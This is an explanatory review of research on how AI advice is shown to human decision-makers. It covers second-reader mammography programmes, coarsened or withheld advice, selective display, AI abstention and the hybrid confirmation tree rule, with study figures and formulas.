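Radiologists call AI a *second reader* when they read the scan first and then check the AI's marks for anything they missed, and a *concurrent reader* when the marks are visible during their only reading. The same software can often work either way, as with one of the lung-scan programs described in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*.

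Reading the image first could protect the radiologist's search as well as their conclusion. In a 2026 experiment on mammograms, radiologists found a median of 71% of cancers without AI but 39% when the AI had missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those cancers less. A radiologist who has already searched the whole image can't skip part of it because the AI found nothing there. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 test cases, far more than radiologists would see in ordinary screening.

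Few studies directly compare the two modes. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) found that AI alone outperformed radiologists using it to read chest X-rays. It lists the timing of the AI's output as one possible influence that researchers still need to test.

In breast screening, "second reader" can also mean a second radiologist. Many programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, so hiding first answers is already normal practice. Some researchers have replaced one radiologist with AI, while others have added AI as an extra reader. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, used AI after two radiologists had finished, to pick out scans for another review. They estimate that this could find 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women than two radiologists alone. The AI in this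 design doesn't influence the first two readings, but someone has to do the extra review.

### The German safety net

The largest deployment with a decide-first element is PRAIM, a study of Germany's breast screening programme (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists read the mammograms of 461,818 women. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and for 260,739 women at least one of the two used the AI software. The other women formed the comparison group.

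The software tags the least suspicious scans, which made up 57% of the total, as "normal" in the list of scans waiting to be read. It also has a *safety net* for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first reads one of these scans without seeing any marks. An alert appears only if they judge it unsuspicious. The alert shows the area the AI flagged, and they have to accept or reject the suggestion.

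The AI rated 3,959 scans in the AI group as suspicious enough for the safety net, and radiologists saw an alert on 2,233 of them. That's about one alert for every 117 women, rare enough for radiologists to take each one seriously. They accepted 1,077. Those alerts led to further tests for 541 women and cancer diagnoses for 204, or one for every 11 alerts shown. These cancers were 12% of those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed them, but another radiologist also read each scan and might have caught some.

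After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with the AI and 38.3 without it, which wasn't a significant difference.

The adjustment makes a big difference to these results. Without it, the figures were 6.4 and 6.0 cancers per 1,000, and 44.5 and 38.4 callbacks. Radiologists chose which scans to read with the AI software, and could see the "normal" tags when they chose. Some read the tagged scans with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI software lacked a useful zoom function. This left more of the cancers in the comparison group and made the AI look less effective than it was.

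Eisemann and colleagues therefore replaced their original analysis with one that gives more weight to radiologists who used both programs and accounts for whether the AI had tagged the scan. In simulated data, this method recovered the right answer. It also found almost no effect for a made-up intervention that shouldn't have had one (0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%). These checks are reassuring, but unlike random assignment, the method can correct only for differences the researchers knew about.

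PRAIM also combines both orders. The alerts came after the radiologist's judgement, but the "normal" tags came before it. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor a safety-net rating. Among the scans the AI considered normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group, where the tag was shown, and 2.3 per 10,000 in the comparison group. The tag may have made them less careful, but the difference is based on only 45 cancers, and the way radiologists chose their scans could also explain it.

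PRAIM shows that a safety net can work in busy clinics. It also shows how often radiologists accept the alerts and how they use the software in ways its designers didn't expect. It can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the tags. Because the comparison group had no AI, it also can't show whether alerts given after a reading work better than marks shown during one.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit either. About 60% of the extra cancers, which amounted to one per 1,000 women, were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that hasn't spread into surrounding tissue and might never cause harm. To judge whether the extra diagnoses help, researchers need to know how many cancers appear between screening appointments. They also need to follow up the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected, some of which may have been right.

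The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned women to breast screening with or without AI. One use of the AI was to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) reports that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screening appointments, compared with 1.76 in the group whose scans two radiologists read without AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Random assignment avoids PRAIM's selection problem, but MASAI didn't compare different reading orders.

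## When should AI advice be withheld or shown only in part?

Before any safety-net alert appears, a radiologist reading a scan is shown less than the software has found, which is much like working with a weaker AI. But the organisation still has the full prediction and can use it to raise an alert later or to settle the case without a person. It would lose that prediction if it weakened the AI itself.

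People respond to the advice they see. If very precise advice makes them stop putting in effort, known as effort crowd-out, the organisation can show them a less precise version and keep the precise one for itself. Agarwal and colleagues developed a way to work out from data whether showing less precise advice would improve decisions.

### Working out what to show

Their method needs an AI that gives each yes-or-no case a probability, such as a 70% chance that a statement is true. The probabilities have to be calibrated, which means that 70% of the statements rated at 70% really are true. Let $V(x)$ be the share of cases that people get right when the screen shows the probability $x$. Someone who simply follows the AI is right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. If the screen shows the exact probability, the best accuracy available on a case is therefore

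$$\max\{V(x),\; x,\; 1-x\}.$$

When $V(x)$ is the largest of the three, a person should decide. Otherwise, automating the case gives better results.

Suppose the AI rates half of all statements at 50% and the other half at 90%. When people see these figures, they get 62% of the first half right and 84% of the second, or 73% overall. The AI could instead show the average, 70%, for every statement. Blurring the figures this way lowers accuracy by three points if people then get 70% right, but raises it by two points if they get 75% right, perhaps because they keep checking when they see 70% rather than 90%.

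Blurring never helps if $V$ is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never falls below the curve. Strong effort crowd-out is one reason $V$ might not be convex. If the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment really were more accurate with the weaker AI, their $V$ can't have been convex.

Automation does even better in this example. On the statements rated at 90%, the AI alone is right 90% of the time, while people are right only 84% of the time. If the AI decides those statements and people decide the rest, overall accuracy is 76%. A perfectly rational person would be at least as accurate as the AI, because they could always follow it. People do worse than the AI when they give their own opinion too much weight.

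Laziness, overconfidence and distrust all affect $V$, so a designer can use the method without knowing which is present. But the method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability shown. A displayed 70% must affect accuracy in the same way whether the AI rated every statement at 70% or the figure is an average of 50% and 90% ratings. That assumption fails if people already know most of what the AI knows, because they can then partly tell which statements it rated at 90%.

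### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues estimated $V$ in July 2024 with 1,501 people, who each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. About 65% were true. The AI, GPT-4o, had no web access, but participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance to win another $20.

Participants got 73.5% right, about what they would have scored by following the AI (73.3%). When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, they were right 62% of the time. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. The estimated curve was close to convex, so the method predicted that people should see the exact probability on any statement left to them.

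In September 2024, about 2,000 other people tried five designs, judging eight statements under each. The table counts automated statements as taking no time.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No advice | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 |
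| People | One of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 44.6 |
| People | Exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| People | No advice | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48.3 |

Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. The largest error was for people with no advice, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for people.

Hiding the advice made people work a little harder. They spent 3.7 seconds longer on each statement and consulted an outside source 69% of the time instead of 63%. But when people judged every statement themselves, hiding the advice lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. When people saw the advice, they mostly reduced their effort on statements that the AI gave a more than 75% or less than 25% chance of being true, where checking was least likely to change the answer. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that seeing the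 advice made people's own judgement, before they combined it with the AI's, only 0.1 points less accurate overall, but 2.7 points less accurate on statements that the AI rated as probably false.

Reducing the advice to a three-level signal, like a traffic light, had no measurable effect on accuracy or effort.

Splitting the statements by the AI's rating shows where advice was useful. The middle row's figure for people with the signal is a prediction.

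| AI's rating (average chance of being true) | People with no advice | People with the three-level signal | Always following the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably false (24%) | 61% | 73% | 76% |
| Uncertain (57%) | 64% | 64% | 57% |
| Probably true (81%) | 74% | 78% | 81% |

Advice helped people most when the AI was confident, but they would have been even more accurate if they had always followed it in those cases. When the AI was uncertain, people were more accurate than it was, and its advice didn't help them. So once the AI decided the confident cases itself, showing people its advice on the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44).

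Selective automation improves accuracy by removing people from more than half of the cases. The published figures imply that the AI got about 15% of the automated statements wrong, and nobody checked them. People would have made more mistakes overall on the same statements, but an organisation that needs a person to answer for each decision can't use selective automation. The reviewers also see only unclear cases, so they get no practice on the rest.

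### Overconfidence, and a better AI

Participants lost accuracy mainly by overrating their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting participants to weight the AI's advice correctly would have added only 0.1. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, however, radiologists judged their own information roughly correctly but gave the AI too little weight. Amateurs may be more prone to overrating themselves and professionals to distrusting the AI, in which case the best display for one group may be wrong for the other.

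Because $V$ describes people, a designer can combine it with a new AI's ratings to predict results without running another experiment. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on a sample of 5,000 statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
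| Best mix of automation and people | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People who saw the older model's advice did slightly better than that model alone, but people who see the newer model's advice are predicted to do 3.4 points worse than the newer model alone. In the best mix of human and AI decisions, people would still decide roughly one in seven statements, but they would add almost nothing because they are only slightly better than the AI on most of those statements.

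Even this may overstate what people could add. The researchers checked 20 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. On the other hand, the predictions assume that people in 2026 would react to a displayed "95%" as people did in 2024. People who have come to trust newer models might follow that figure more readily, which would raise the predicted accuracy of people working with advice.

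### When a simple yes or no works better

An experiment with loan specialists seems to contradict the finding that blurring doesn't help. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 149 specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to approve or deny real past loan applications. Each specialist judged ten applications with no AI, ten with the AI's exact probability of repayment, and ten with each of three simpler signals. Each of these signals showed only whether the probability was above or below a single cutoff, which was 30%, 50% or 70%. Specialists earned 10 cents for each correct decision.

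With the 50% cutoff, participants made the right decision 74% of the time, compared with 70% when they saw the exact probability and 68% with no AI. The other two cutoffs led to 69% and 67%, so simplifying the advice helped only with the 50% cutoff. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time.

The AI had access to everything on the application form, so the specialists knew nothing that it had missed. They gave weight to their own reading anyway, which amounted to counting the same evidence twice. Suppose half of all applicants repay. A specialist's own reading suggests a 35% chance of repayment, and the AI gives 60%. Someone who treats these as independent pieces of evidence multiplies the odds:

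$$\frac{0.35}{0.65}\times\frac{0.60}{0.40}\approx 0.81,$$

which is a probability of about 45%, so they deny the loan. But the AI's 60% already takes into account everything they noticed, so they should have approved it. Now suppose they see only "above 50%", and applications with that message have a 75% chance of repayment on average. The same calculation gives

$$\frac{0.35}{0.65}\times\frac{0.75}{0.25}\approx 1.62,$$

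or about 62%, and they approve.

The simpler message works here because it groups a borderline case with much stronger ones, but it also makes the strong cases less persuasive. If the AI gives 95% and the specialist's own reading suggests 10%, the exact figure persuades the specialist to approve but "above 50%" doesn't. Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory shows roughly where to put the cutoff, but whether the simpler message works better than the exact probability depends on how many cases of each kind there are.

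The cutoff should be the probability of repayment at which someone who saw only the AI's estimate would switch from denying the loan to approving it. The cutoff was 50% in the experiment because both kinds of mistake mattered equally. If a bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, the cutoff should be 80%.

Giving these specialists less information didn't make them work harder, contrary to the argument for weakening an AI. They took 42.6 seconds per application with the 50% cutoff, about three seconds less than with the exact probability. The simpler signal seems to have raised accuracy by making the AI's advice easier to follow rather than by keeping the specialists more engaged.

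That also helps explain why the two experiments had different results. The fact-checkers could search the web, which GPT-4o couldn't, so they could contribute information when its confidence was low. The specialists had nothing to add, and they did better the more closely they followed the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a two-way signal would be best in their setting too if the aim were to get people to follow the AI.

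If accuracy were all that mattered, the bank would do best to automate every loan decision. Dreyfuss and Hoong rule this out because, for legal reasons, lenders often have to keep a person responsible. They also argue that as AI systems get access to more data, people will increasingly have no information that the AI lacks. But a specialist who has phoned an applicant's employer may know something the software doesn't. To weigh that information against the AI's prediction, the specialist would need to know whether the AI's probability was 51% or 99%, which a two-way signal doesn't show.

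### Choosing case by case

All of these displays apply one fixed rule to everyone. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that choosing a cutoff for each specialist would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points, but Agarwal and colleagues predict little benefit from tailoring their designs to individuals. Other researchers have tried to vary the display by case. In 2023, Ma and colleagues proposed showing advice when a model predicts the AI will do better than the person.

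That doesn't guarantee that the advice will help, because of overreliance and underreliance. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, therefore compare how often people make mistakes on similar cases with and without the advice. If $r_0(x)$ is the chance of a mistake without advice on a case with features $x$, and $r_1(x)$ is the chance with it, the value of showing the advice is

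$$r_0(x) - r_1(x).$$

The system should show advice only when this value is positive. If it can show advice on only 30% of cases, it should choose those with the highest values. These may not be the cases that look most uncertain, because advice on a hard case may be no better than the person's own guess.

Giacchetta and colleagues first tested the idea on decisions that other people had already made. People spotting fraudulent emails were right 79% of the time without the AI and 76% with it. The system reached about 81% by using the AI in up to 30% of cases. A rule that showed advice on the most uncertain emails never did better than showing none. On blurry photographs, people were right 77% of the time alone and 85% with advice. The system had to show advice on most of the photographs to reach 86%.

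Across two further experiments, 545 new people each judged 20 emails or photographs. Either the system decided when to show advice, or participants asked for it. Advice was available for at most 6 or 14 of the 20 items.

| | System chooses | Person asks |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs: accuracy | 80% | 77% |
| Photographs: followed the advice | 91% | 93% |
| Emails: accuracy | 82% | 83% |
| Emails: followed the advice | 85% | 96% |

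The system's choices significantly improved results on photographs but made no clear difference on emails. If people had always followed the email advice the system chose to show, their accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82%.

Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people may value information less when they didn't ask for it. But people usually ask when they're unsure, and will then follow almost any reasonable advice. When the system chooses, some of the advice goes to people who have already made up their minds. The researchers compared the same emails under both designs, but this doesn't remove the difference in confidence. Neither experiment included people who always saw the advice, so the results don't show whether selective display works better than a normal AI-first workflow.

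A system can also vary how much of its advice it shows. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), an AI narrowed the options in a wildfire-fighting game and left the player to choose among them. Among 1,600 participants, those with the shortlist did about 30% better than those playing alone and over 2% better than the AI alone. This is one of the few cases in which people with partial advice beat the AI. A shortlist prevents some of the worst choices while leaving people a real decision. These comparisons don't show whether people would have done as well if shown the AI's single best move.

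Another option is to show the advice along with the AI's confidence in it. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) found that people planning meals for diabetes became more accurate and reported more engagement when they could see confidence levels. But that group had only 18 people, and they had already answered each question alone and then with plain AI advice, so some of the improvement may have come from those earlier steps.

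Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let software learn which kind of help to give. The software might show all of a recommendation, part of it or none. Offline reinforcement learning uses records of past decisions to find which choices lead to the best results, so the software doesn't have to experiment on new users. According to Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), Buçinca and her colleague Krzysztof Gajos think this could produce strategies that improve accuracy and also support people's skills.

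Such software could make people more or less engaged, depending on what the designer rewards it for. If it is rewarded only for correct decisions today, it will favour whatever display gets the right answer quickest, even if people learn nothing. If it is rewarded for how well people later decide without AI, it may favour hiding answers they could have worked out themselves.

It can also be hard to explain why a learned system hid something. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of the field, notes that people can inspect fixed rules, but these tend to fail when conditions change. Learned systems adapt better, but almost none of the reviewed work addresses what they should be allowed to do, and to whom. If a hospital's software hides a correct warning because it predicted that the doctor would do better alone, someone will want to know how it made that prediction.

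### What people infer when advice is missing

Withholding advice in one case can affect how people treat it in the next. The theoretical model in *When not to help* (2025) assumes that the AI is always right but that people don't always follow it. If someone would be right with probability $p$ alone and follows the advice with probability $z$, showing it raises their accuracy by

$$z(1-p).$$

Advice can raise people's accuracy by at most 5 percentage points on easy cases they would get right 95% of the time alone, but by up to 50 points on cases they would get right half the time. If constant advice makes people stop listening, it could be worth withholding it on easy cases so that they pay attention to it on hard ones.

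Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether silence has this effect. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Everyone answered first, then saw the AI's response and could change their answer. In one group, the AI always gave advice. In the other, participants saw only the message "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

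| Share who switched | AI always advised | AI sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The effect of silence differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.016), but the fall among people with less confidence in their skills could be chance. People's ratings of their own skills predicted how they responded to silence, but their actual accuracy didn't.

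Silence seems to have done more to prevent a decline in people's willingness to listen than to increase it. Among confident people whose first answer was wrong, those who always got advice followed it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. For those who experienced silence, the rate rose from 61% to 67%. These figures come from only 182 decisions, and neither change was statistically significant by itself.

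Wolczynski and colleagues think the AI's silence helped because people didn't have to compare every recommendation with their own view. Confident people who experienced this silence reported less mental burden (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that the reduced burden accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points by which confident people's acceptance rose.

The comparison group may also have become less receptive because their advice was unusually irritating. Each decision had two equally good options. On the two decisions where the other group got no advice, this group was advised to choose a different option from the one they had picked, even if theirs was just as good. Repeated disagreement like this could make people stop listening. The researchers found no sign that people who were contradicted more often became less receptive, but this group had too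 few confident people to rule this out.

Participants in this experiment were also told that the AI would give advice when it judged its input to be beneficial, although the software chose the silent cases at random. Without an explanation, people have to guess why there is no advice, because the screen looks the same whatever the reason. A wrong guess can do harm. People have reason to take extra care if the AI withholds advice when its confidence is low, since that leaves them with the hard cases, but they have reason to move on if it withholds advice when it predicts they will be right, since those cases are the easy ones.

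People may read a missing mark as an all-clear even when nobody has told them to. In the mammography experiment described earlier, radiologists looked less at cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The German safety net reduces this risk because any alert comes after the radiologist has read the scan. But a radiologist who has missed something could still be reassured when no alert appears, especially if they don't know that the safety net covers only a small share of scans.

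Explaining the rule for withholding advice is the honest solution, and it can make the absence of advice informative. When the AI in the fact-checking experiment decided the cases it was confident about and withheld its advice on the rest, participants were told that 57% of the statements they received were true, compared with 65% of all statements. They could then allow for the AI having already removed the clearer ones. The explanation also has to cover technical failures, because staff who have learned that a blank screen means an easy case will be less careful when the server goes down.

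## Should people revise their first judgement, or should a rule combine it with the AI's?

People who see AI advice after making a first judgement still have to work out which answer is better, and they often keep their own. A fixed rule can choose the final answer instead. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a rule they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without AI advice. On a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only when the first disagrees with the AI.

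### An example with independent errors

Suppose that each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Out of a hundred cases, the first person and the AI are both right on 56 and both wrong on 6. They disagree on the other 38, and the second person gets 70% of those right, or 26.6. The team is therefore right 82.6% of the time, more often than the AI or either person alone. Each case takes 1.38 human judgements on average.

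If people are right with probability $h$ and the AI with probability $a$, team accuracy is

$$ha + h^2(1-a) + h(1-h)a = h^2 + 2h(1-h)\,a.$$

If the AI is 95% accurate, the team is 88.9% accurate, six points lower than the AI alone. Even a perfect AI would raise the team's accuracy to only 91%, because the two people would outvote it when both are wrong.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves that the condition given earlier for people who decide first also applies to any rule that accepts whatever the person and the AI agree on. Such a rule beats a more accurate AI only if its overrides are right more often than wrong. In the example, two people together override the 80% AI on 17 of every 100 cases and are right on 9.8 of them. They override the 95% AI on 11 cases and are right on only about 2.5. For people who are right 70%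 of the time, the rule no longer beats the AI once the AI is more than about 84.5% accurate.

A more accurate second person makes the team much more accurate. If they are right 90% of the time, team accuracy rises to 90.2% with the 80%-accurate AI and 95.3% with the 95%-accurate one. Since the second person sees only a minority of cases, an organisation could reserve its best people for this job.

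### Ten sets of existing data

Berger and colleagues tested the rule by recombining answers from earlier experiments. Their ten datasets contain 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, they took every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI, applied the rule, averaged the results and compared the average with the accuracy of people who had received the AI's advice.

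The rule did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3), although four datasets had individual intervals that included zero. The most direct comparison comes from four of the experiments, in which people judged the same cases alone before revising their answers with the AI's advice. In those experiments, the rule did better by 3.3 to 5.8 points.

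But the rule also used more human work, because a second person had to step in on 20% to 49% of cases, whereas the people with advice worked alone. Berger and colleagues didn't test letting advised people get a second opinion too, so some of the gain may come from the second person rather than from hiding the AI's advice.

The choice of second person also mattered in the data. In the five experiments where the same people worked with and without advice, the researchers divided them into three groups by their unaided accuracy. When someone from the top group broke the ties, people in the bottom group were 17 points more accurate under the rule than with advice. When the tiebreaker came from the bottom group, all three groups were less accurate under the rule than with advice, by 1 to 3.3 points.

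Four of the datasets also included people who saw explanations, in 16 different versions. Berger and colleagues count the rule as better than 11 of these, about equal to two and worse than three. This count overstates the evidence for the rule. In three of the 11 comparisons, people saw an explanation, such as highlighted words, but not the AI's answer, so the rule had information they lacked. In seven of the other eight, the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The exception was a group of dermatologists, for whom the rule was about 3 points more accurate than advice with an explanation.

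All three of the rule's losses came from an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time, so a human tiebreaker was little better than chance. The AI was right 87% of the time. The rule beat plain advice by 6.6 points but lost by 6.0 to advice that came with a statement of the AI's accuracy. Telling people the AI's accuracy therefore seems to have raised their own accuracy by about 13 points over plain advice, twice the rule's gain.

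### Why people with advice did worse

Berger and colleagues explain the results with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Here, the task is to tell right advice from wrong advice when it contradicts one's own answer. Let $H$ be the share of right advice that people accept in these cases, and $F$ the share of wrong advice. Their ability to discriminate between the two, $d'$, and their reluctance to accept advice, $c$, are

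$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A $d'$ of zero means that people can't tell good advice from bad. A positive $c$ means that they lean towards rejecting advice, whatever its quality.

Across the ten datasets, people accepted 34% of the right advice that contradicted them and 20% of the wrong advice. These averages give a $d'$ of about 0.4 and a $c$ of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and used the advice too little. In the earlier example, people who responded this way to an AI that is 80% accurate would be right about 75% of the time, compared with 82.6% under the rule. To match the rule while accepting 20% of the wrong advice, they would have to accept 64% of the right advice.

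Tiebreakers, who never saw the advice, matched the AI's answer 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. Under the same formulas, their $d'$ is about 0.5, barely higher than for people with advice, but their $c$ is about −0.3. So the rule seems to have done better mainly because it sided with the AI more often. In every 100 cases, the first person and the AI disagreed on about 34, and the AI was right on 21 of those. The tiebreakers were also right on about 21, so on average the rule did no better than always siding with the AI.

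The estimates of how often people accepted advice are rough. In four of the datasets, different people worked with and without the AI, so the researchers inferred acceptance from differences between the groups. Where everyone working without the AI gave the same answer as the AI, they recorded an acceptance rate of zero, which probably understates how willing people were to accept advice. The model correctly identified the better approach in 37 of 41 comparisons, but it used acceptance rates from the same data, so this result shows that the model describes these data well, not that it could predict results in a new setting.

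Campagner and colleagues found a similar reluctance in seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. The final diagnoses were more accurate than both the doctors alone and the AI alone in only three studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors. Doctors in those four studies kept a wrong first answer 66% of the time when the AI was right, but gave up a right one only 14% of the time when the AI was wrong. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that doctors were instead too reluctant to accept the AI's corrections.

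### What happens when the AI is wrong

The rule was more accurate on average than people with advice, but less accurate when the AI was wrong. In those cases, it was 11.9 percentage points less accurate than people with advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people without AI. When the AI was right, the rule was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so compared with people with advice, the rule gained about eight right answers per hundred cases and lost about three. Cognitive forcing had the opposite effect in the meal experiment, where it helped people when the AI was wrong and hurt them when it was right.

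The rule itself causes some of the loss. When the AI is wrong, the final answer can be right only if both people are right. In the earlier example, both are right 49% of the time, whereas one person alone would be right 70% of the time. An organisation that keeps people involved mainly to catch the AI's mistakes could use this rule to raise its average accuracy, but catch fewer of those mistakes.

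The rest of the loss comes from cases that are hard for everyone. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, tiebreakers would be equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong. In the ten datasets, tiebreakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% of the time when the AI was wrong.

### When errors overlap

*The hybrid confirmation tree*, a companion paper by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), models overlapping errors by assuming that one judge copies another in some share of cases and otherwise decides independently. The copying stands in for anything that leads people to the same answer, such as similar training or a misleading photograph.

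The next table applies this model to people who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time. Where the AI overlaps with the first person, it copies them in 20% of cases. Where the two people overlap, the second copies the first in 40% of cases. Each judge's accuracy stays the same throughout.

| Whose answers overlap | Team accuracy | Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Human judgements per case |
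|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 82.6% | 49% | 1.38 |
| AI and first person | 80.9% | 34% | 1.30 |
| The two people | 77.6% | 57% | 1.38 |
| Both | 76.6% | 40% | 1.30 |

When the AI makes the same mistakes as the first person, they agree on more wrong answers, and the second person, who only breaks ties, never reviews them. When the two people make the same mistakes, the second often repeats the first's error, and together they outvote a correct AI. If the second person copies the first in just 21% of cases, the team is no more accurate than the AI alone.

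The companion paper also compares the rule with a majority vote among three people on six datasets, some of them the same as before. The rule was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. However, the AI alone was more accurate than the rule on all six datasets. On five of them, people's answers resembled each other's more than they resembled the AI's, which is the kind of overlap that lowers accuracy most in the table.

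More complex rules have similar limits. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that when people and AIs give calibrated probabilities, any fixed rule for turning these into a yes or no will sometimes do worse than the least accurate of them, unless it almost always follows the same person or AI. To avoid this, a designer needs to know something about how their errors are related. For example, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that improvement can be guaranteed when the AI tends to err where people don't. Asking people for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers may not help much either, since it had little benefit in the fact-checking experiment once the AI decided the cases it was confident about.

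### How much the first judgement counts

Under the rule, the first person's answer changes the outcome whenever the AI and the second person would disagree. In the example, they would disagree in 38% of cases if the AI is 80% accurate and in about 30% if it is 99% accurate. Someone who checks the advice of a 99% accurate AI can improve at most 1% of cases. A careful first judgement therefore stays useful however accurate the AI becomes, though people may need an incentive to make one.

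Unfortunately, much of that usefulness comes from the rule's weakness. When the AI is right 99% of the time, the first person's care matters mostly because, if the second person is mistaken, a mistake by the first could let the two of them outvote the AI. The team would be right only 90.6% of the time. Much as with weakening the AI, people have more to do because some of the AI's accuracy is wasted.

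The datasets can't show whether people would work harder under this rule, because the answers came from other experiments, whose participants didn't know their judgements would later be combined with an AI's or used to break a tie.

The rule also prevents both people from considering the AI's reasons. If the AI detects a tiny fracture that both doctors missed, they outvote it without seeing its mark, which might have helped them recognise the fracture immediately. In the example with the 80% AI, both people are wrong and the AI is right in about seven of every hundred cases. The two people can't learn from each other's reasons either. In a small experiment with logic puzzles, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*) found that discussion with other students improved performance more than AI support did.

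### Letting the tiebreaker see the AI's answer

In one version of the rule, tested in breast screening, the final judges do see what the AI found. British programmes send disagreements between a mammogram's two readers to arbitration, where other readers make the final decision. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with AI, using past scans from 45,602 women. Pairs of readers then arbitrated, and could see the AI's marks and the first reader's decision. One of the two screening centres arbitrated only disagreements, as the hybrid confirmation tree does, while the other also arbitrated cases where the first reader and the AI both recommended calling the woman back.

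The AI version did about as well as two human readers. It identified 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0% for two readers, and correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women, compared with 96.5%. Both cancer figures are low because the total includes cancers that doctors found only after the screening, up to the next round about three years later.

Arbitrators rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, but they also rejected 93 of its correct alarms, most of them for cancers that doctors hadn't found at the original screening. The first reader or the AI had flagged 34% of the cancers that were found at the next round, but only 8% were still flagged after arbitration. Arbitrators overruled the AI in the 93 cases even though they could see its marks, but in at least 36 of them the marks were in the wrong place, which gave arbitrators a good reason to doubt it.

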